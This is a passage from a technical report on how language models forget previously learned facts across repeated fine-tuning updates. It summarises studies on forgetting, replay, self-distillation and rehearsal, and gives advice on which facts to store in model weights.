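| **Users constantly ask** | Training with self-distillation if searches often fail or the wait matters, otherwise retrieval | Retrieval, or a separate adapter or small model rebuilt each month if the wait matters |

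Training is a weaker option for facts that change every month, even if users ask about them a million times a day. The developer could afford the computation at that volume, but the model would confidently give outdated answers until the next run finished. Training each new version on top of the last could also make the model forget more of what it previously knew. If the developer restarted from the original weights every month, the model would forget about the same number of facts each time, instead of more with every update.

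The first assumption is the least certain. Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss on a model with 1.5 billion weights, using one type of question and no restatements. A larger model might lose less, and thousands of rewrites per passage might make it lose more. The loss also depends heavily on the names. If the new facts concerned part numbers that resembled random identifiers, the measured loss would be 2.1 points, and ordinary training would do better once the new facts exceeded 1.4% of questions. A developer can replace the assumption with a measurement by setting aside a few hundred old facts about similar subjects, checking that the model knows them, and asking about them again after a trial run.

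## Models that are updated again and again

Developers who store new facts in a model's weights usually do so more than once, because products, prices and office-holders change. A continual learner is a model whose weights developers keep updating after its first training. Each update can damage the model's knowledge of facts from pre-training and from earlier updates.

### Facts from one update lost in the next

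Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, measured how much later training makes a model forget facts it learned earlier. They trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 2,000 unfamiliar facts until it got them all right, trained it on a second dataset, and then retested it on the original facts. Those facts were trivia, questions about obscure subjects, or pairs of random strings. The second dataset held either other facts or ordinary material such as chat, code and mathematics. The table gives the percentage of the original facts that the model still got right, averaged over several second datasets.

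| First set of facts | After other facts | After chat, code or mathematics | After other facts mixed with general text | After other facts mixed with general text, with random words in the first update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 39.8 | 57.9 | 90.6 | 88.9 |
| Obscure subjects | 47.0 | 58.4 | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Random strings | 13.5 | 38.9 | 27.8 | 53.2 |

Training on other facts did more damage on average than training on ordinary material, but there were large exceptions. The model retained only 9.4% of its trivia after training on one set of school mathematics problems, but 87.6% after training on another set of mathematics problems. The damage also varied by model. After training on three of the fact datasets, Mistral 7B retained 83.2% of its trivia, compared with 37.8% for Llama 3.

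The last two columns show results for the remedy, which Chen and colleagues call REMIX. The developer adds two parts of unrelated text to each part of training data. General text worked best in the second update, and random words helped only in the first. On Mistral, which had forgotten little trivia, REMIX lowered the score slightly, to 80.5%.

Chen and colleagues motivate the method with an approximation for a single training step:

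change in loss on the old facts ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

Here η is the learning rate, and g_old and g_new are the gradients, the directions in which the loss on the old and new facts rises fastest. If they point in opposing directions, a step that lowers the loss on the new facts raises it on the old ones. Adding unrelated text can change the direction of the combined step and reduce this conflict. But the researchers had trained the model on the first facts until its loss was almost zero, so g_old was almost zero too. The formula can therefore help with intuition, but it can't explain drops of 50 points.

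Replaying some of the first facts also recovered others. When a second update on ordinary material included a tenth of the first facts, accuracy on the first set rose from 40.1% to 83.9%. The few hundred replayed facts can't have taught the model the rest, so it must still have stored many facts that it had stopped giving. When the second update was on other facts, the same amount of replay never brought accuracy above 60%.

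Kaplan and colleagues found that random identifiers do almost no harm when a model learns them as new facts. Chen and colleagues instead tested random strings as the old facts, and found that later training largely erased them. A second batch of random strings cut accuracy on the first to 0.5%, as expected from interference between similar strings. Real-world facts from one dataset also cut it to 2.1%, although they have little in common with random strings. The forgetting law could explain this second drop only if freshly memorised strings have very small margins, which is plausible but untested. A company that added part numbers every month might therefore keep the model's general knowledge intact but lose last month's part numbers.

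### Which new facts survive later training

Some new facts last much longer. Before the vermilion experiments, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024, *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*) inserted false stories into the training data of an eight-billion-weight version of PaLM, the predecessor of PaLM 2. Each story contradicted common knowledge in several places and came in 200 versions. The rest of the training data taught the model to follow instructions. The model still predicted the stories' key words 10,000 training steps after the last story appeared, and it retained some stories after only ten appearances.

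The model remembered the readable false stories much longer than plausible stories with the same key words or the false stories with their words shuffled. This agrees with the poor retention of random strings, but it rests on only five base stories, and the test measured only whether the model could complete the original text. The later training also consisted of instructions, which on average did less damage than new facts in the experiments on Llama 3.

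Varied wording helps a model use a new fact, and it also seems to protect facts the model learned earlier. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers taught a model one fact and then ten more in a fixed order, repeating this for 24 different first facts. When they taught the later facts through varied examples, the model kept 44% to 48% of the first facts, depending on how they had taught those. When they instead repeated a single statement of each later fact, retention fell by 37.6 points, to about 8%. How they had taught the first fact made little difference.

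### Lost for good or only hidden

In the same study, a Qwen 3 model with four billion weights learned 20 facts in a row. Sometimes it could no longer answer questions about an early fact but still gave the original statement of that fact a raised probability. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) examined this on a larger scale in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They pre-trained a model on text about 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people.

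Within 150 steps, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To test whether the model had lost the facts, Zheng and colleagues trained copies of it for one epoch on questions about half of the original people, then tested them on the other half. Copies made during the early drop scored close to 100%, and those made at the end scored 96%, so nearly all the facts were still in the weights. The researchers call this spurious forgetting and attribute it to the loss of the first task's alignment, meaning the model's ability to apply its knowledge to that kind of question.

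Keeping the old answers available was harder. With no special measures, accuracy on questions about the original people ended at 11.2%. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to important weights, raised it to 13.5%. Freezing the bottom seven layers and stopping early raised it to 44.2%, and replaying a fifth of the old questions raised it to 76.9%. When Llama 3 learned 10,000 real facts in ten batches, freezing one layer after the first batch raised its average score from 62.5% to 70.9%, but freezing three lowered it to 56.3%.

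In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) explain how old facts can become hidden in a model and later return without replay. They pre-trained a transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B, whose answers came from separate lists. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from B's list. Recall of group A collapsed before the model had learned the new people, partly recovered as it learned them, and then declined slowly. When the new answers came from both lists, recall declined slowly without first collapsing.

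Their explanation starts from a key with two parts:

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

The vector μ is common to all the facts, such as the wording "The hometown of … is", while e is specific to one fact, and α sets how much the facts share. In their model, training on new facts moves the internal vector of every old fact by an amount proportional to

−α × (average error on the new facts)

When all the new answers come from one list, the errors push in the same direction and the model's answers about every old fact shift toward that list, but the errors mostly cancel when the new answers are spread out. This supports the suggestion that the common push cancelled in the experiment with a million identifiers because the countries were balanced.

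The recovery depends on normalisation, a step that rescales each internal vector to a fixed length. A large common shift leaves less of that length for the part specific to each fact. This eventually hurts recall of the new facts too, so training reverses the shift. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact accumulate and cause the slow decline.

OLMo 2, an open model with one billion weights, recovered its recall of old facts when the new facts paired invented people with random companies, cities and languages, but not when they matched real products with their manufacturers. Palit and colleagues think this is because the kind of product is a clue to the kind of manufacturer, so the common shift keeps helping and training never reverses it. Removing the largest single component from the change in each weight matrix brought back most of the old facts in both cases, but lost some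 of the new ones. Palit and colleagues tested only one pre-trained model, and the two sets of new facts differed in other ways.

### Ten updates of 10,000 facts

Kaplan and colleagues derived their forgetting law for a single fine-tuning run, so applying it to a series of runs is an inference. Under the law, a model loses a fact when the accumulated disturbance exceeds the fact's margin. The typical disturbance grows as √S, where S is the sum of the squared overlaps between the old fact and all the new ones. This sum doesn't depend on how a developer divides the new facts among runs, so ten updates of 10,000 similar facts give the same S as one update of 100,000. The typical disturbance is then √10, or about 3.2, times that of one update of 10,000.

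The two schedules match only if stored facts keep their margins between updates, apart from these random disturbances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fact starts with a margin of 3 units and that the disturbance from one update follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The chance of losing the fact in the first update is then about 0.1%.

| Between updates, the margin | Chance that the answer is wrong after ten updates |
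|---|---|
| Changes only through the random disturbances | 17%, the same as after one update of 100,000 facts |
| Also shrinks by 0.2 units per update | 38% |
| Returns to 3 through rehearsal before each update | about 1% |

Compounding the loss from a single update gives a much more pessimistic forecast. A model trained on 10,000 name-like towns lost 10.3% of its old facts. If every update removed that share of the surviving facts, ten updates would remove 66%. In one run with a million such towns, the loss was only 39 points, so under the law the loss for 100,000 towns, the total across ten updates, would be between 10 and 39 points. Compounding is too pessimistic if the first update removes the weakest facts and leaves the stronger ones.

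Margins may not stay the same over repeated updates. Each new batch restarts the systematic shift toward the new answers, and some of that shift might remain after ten batches. The shift that never reversed in OLMo 2 would be an example. The two schedules also treat the new facts differently, because a single run of 100,000 gives the model practice on every new fact in every epoch, while a series gives it no more practice on the first batch after the first run.

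An experiment with invented towns could show whether repeated updates do more damage than a single large one. One copy of a model would learn 100,000 invented towns with realistic names in a single run, and a second would learn the same towns in ten runs, with equal learning rates and numbers of passes. A third would also learn them in ten runs but rehearse some familiar facts between runs. Each run would be followed by a test of both accuracy and margins on held-out facts, because margins could shrink for several updates before any answer changed. If margins shrank more in the second copy than in the first, that would suggest that splitting the training into repeated updates adds to the loss.

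### Testing what the model knows after each update

Each update puts the SliCK labels out of date, because the model learns about unfamiliar towns like Bergadena and may forget familiar ones like Milan. In *Gradual Learning*, one round of training moved thousands of facts into the highest category. A developer who filters the next batch with the old labels would remove facts the model now knows and keep some it has forgotten. Old labels would also spoil a KnownPatch, because its final batch of supposedly familiar questions might contain facts that are now unfamiliar.

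Labelling every fact again after each update would take more than 150 million answers over ten updates for a dataset like the one in the 2024 experiment. A random sample is enough to estimate how many facts the model has lost overall. With 1,000 facts and 170 answers each, a tester needs 170,000 answers, and if the model has lost 10% of the facts, the estimate will usually be within two percentage points of the truth. The sample should include extra facts whose subjects resemble those in the latest batch, because most of the losses are likely to be among them. The developer still has to test every candidate fact in the next batch, because each one needs its own label.

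Recall can collapse early in an update and then recover, so a test partway through may overstate the lasting damage. Even at the end, a low score doesn't show whether the model has lost the facts. The recovery test from Zheng and colleagues would help, in which the developer briefly trains a throwaway copy on some old questions and tests it on others. If accuracy returns, rehearsal may be enough, without teaching the facts again.

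### A new reference copy for each update

Self-distillation keeps a model close to a teacher. Kaplan and colleagues used a copy of the model made after one epoch of training on familiar facts. If a developer keeps the same teacher for the second update, that teacher has not been trained on the first batch of new facts, so it can't help the model retain them. Chen and colleagues tried a similar penalty, which kept the model close to what they call the original reference model. It did not help. Llama 3 kept 38.9% of its trivia with the penalty and 37.8% without it. This is the expected result if the reference was the model from before the first batch, as the name suggests.

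Freezing a fresh copy of the model as the teacher before each update would protect the latest facts. It would also preserve mistakes from earlier updates, because the penalty trains the model to match the teacher's answers even when they are wrong. Before freezing the new teacher, a developer could test it on old facts and retrain it on the ones it had forgotten. The familiar facts used in the teacher's first epoch would also need new labels.

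Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use a teacher that changes during training. For each question, the teacher's prompt includes a worked example or source text, while the student, the model being trained, gets only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its token probabilities toward the teacher's. Because the new fact is in the teacher's prompt, the teacher's probabilities favour the new answer, whereas training toward the frozen teacher of Kaplan and colleagues discourages it. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, so no one has to pick a new copy for each update, but the teacher also picks up the student's errors.

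Researchers taught the seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 about natural disasters of 2025 using about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles. Indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, depended on the new facts without asking for them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Every detail right | Correct, with no false statement | Indirect questions |
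|---|---|---|---|
| Right article in the prompt | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| Continued pre-training | 9 | 37 | 7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions | 80 | 95 | 80 |
| Their self-distillation | 89 | 100 | 98 |

Their sequential experiment trained one model on science questions, then tool use, then medical reasoning. The model kept each earlier skill with self-distillation, but with ordinary fine-tuning it lost most of each skill once training on the next began. Because the experiment taught skills rather than successive batches of facts, it doesn't show that a model would remember the disasters of 2025 after training on those of 2026. The researchers measured older abilities by averaging six general benchmarks, which could miss the loss of individual facts. Self-distillation needs about 2.5 times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning and takes four times as long. It also did worse than ordinary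 fine-tuning on a three-billion-weight model, which learns poorly from examples in its prompt.

Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, replace old data with text the model generates before an update. During the update, a penalty keeps the model's probabilities on that text close to what they were. This nearly eliminated forgetting, except in models that had little capacity left. Zheng and colleagues had much less success with generated replay, because fewer than a fifth of the old questions and answers their model wrote passed basic checks. The penalty may explain the difference. Training on an invented answer teaches the model that answer, while matching the old probabilities also preserves whatever probability the model gave to the right one.

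### Updates in sequence, as measured in 2026

Shenfeld and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that AI systems remain static after deployment, adapting through retrieval or prompting without changing their weights. Neither of the two systems below was in public use when researchers measured its retention, so this section has no evidence on how well a deployed model retains old facts through regular updates.

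Xu and colleagues added their news articles from 2025 to a model in stages, from 20,000 up to 100,000 articles. Accuracy on news questions fell from about 27% to 12% when they trained all the weights, but stayed above 30% with RING, which stores news in separate feed-forward layers. Mixing original data into each update raised accuracy only to about 18% when all the weights were trained. These figures don't measure how well the model kept its earlier knowledge. Xu and colleagues consider RING a poor fit for knowledge that changes quickly, because updating that knowledge requires more training.

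*In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports training the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 on six successive batches of 500 facts. Each update also rehearsed half of the material from every earlier batch. At the end, the model recalled between 94% and 119% of what it had first learned from each earlier batch. Figures above 100% mean that later rehearsal improved recall. However, average recall across the six batches was only about 59%, and the paper describes the baseline as shrinking, which suggests that the model initially learned less from later batches.

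This kind of rehearsal takes more compute with each update. At the sixth update, the model rehearses 1,250 old facts alongside 500 new ones. By the hundredth, the same method would require rehearsing 24,750 old facts.

### Choosing what to write into the weights

Each unfamiliar fact a model learns adds to the rehearsal needed in later updates, so a developer should first ask whether the task needs the fact. An assistant that drafts replies to customers has to learn the tone and layout of a good reply, but it can take the order number from the prompt. If the training examples contain facts like this, the developer can remove those facts or train only the attention layers.

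Among the facts a task needs, those the model sometimes recalls correctly are the safest to train on. Training on them improved accuracy in the 2024 experiment, and strengthening them requires smaller changes to the model than storing new facts. Completely unfamiliar facts do more damage, and a later batch can easily overwrite them.

Before each update, a developer can compare the new names with known ones in the model's internal representations. The comparison should include names from earlier updates, because new part numbers may do almost no harm to what the model knows about cities but a lot of harm to what it learned about part numbers last month. The answers need checking as well, because if every product in a batch comes from one manufacturer, the errors will all shift in the same direction. Spreading the answers more widely within each update should reduce this shift.

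How long a fact will stay true matters too. The false stories that Sun and colleagues inserted in 2024 lasted for 10,000 steps without repetition, and an outdated price might be just as hard to remove. This is another reason to leave facts that will expire on a known date in a search index.
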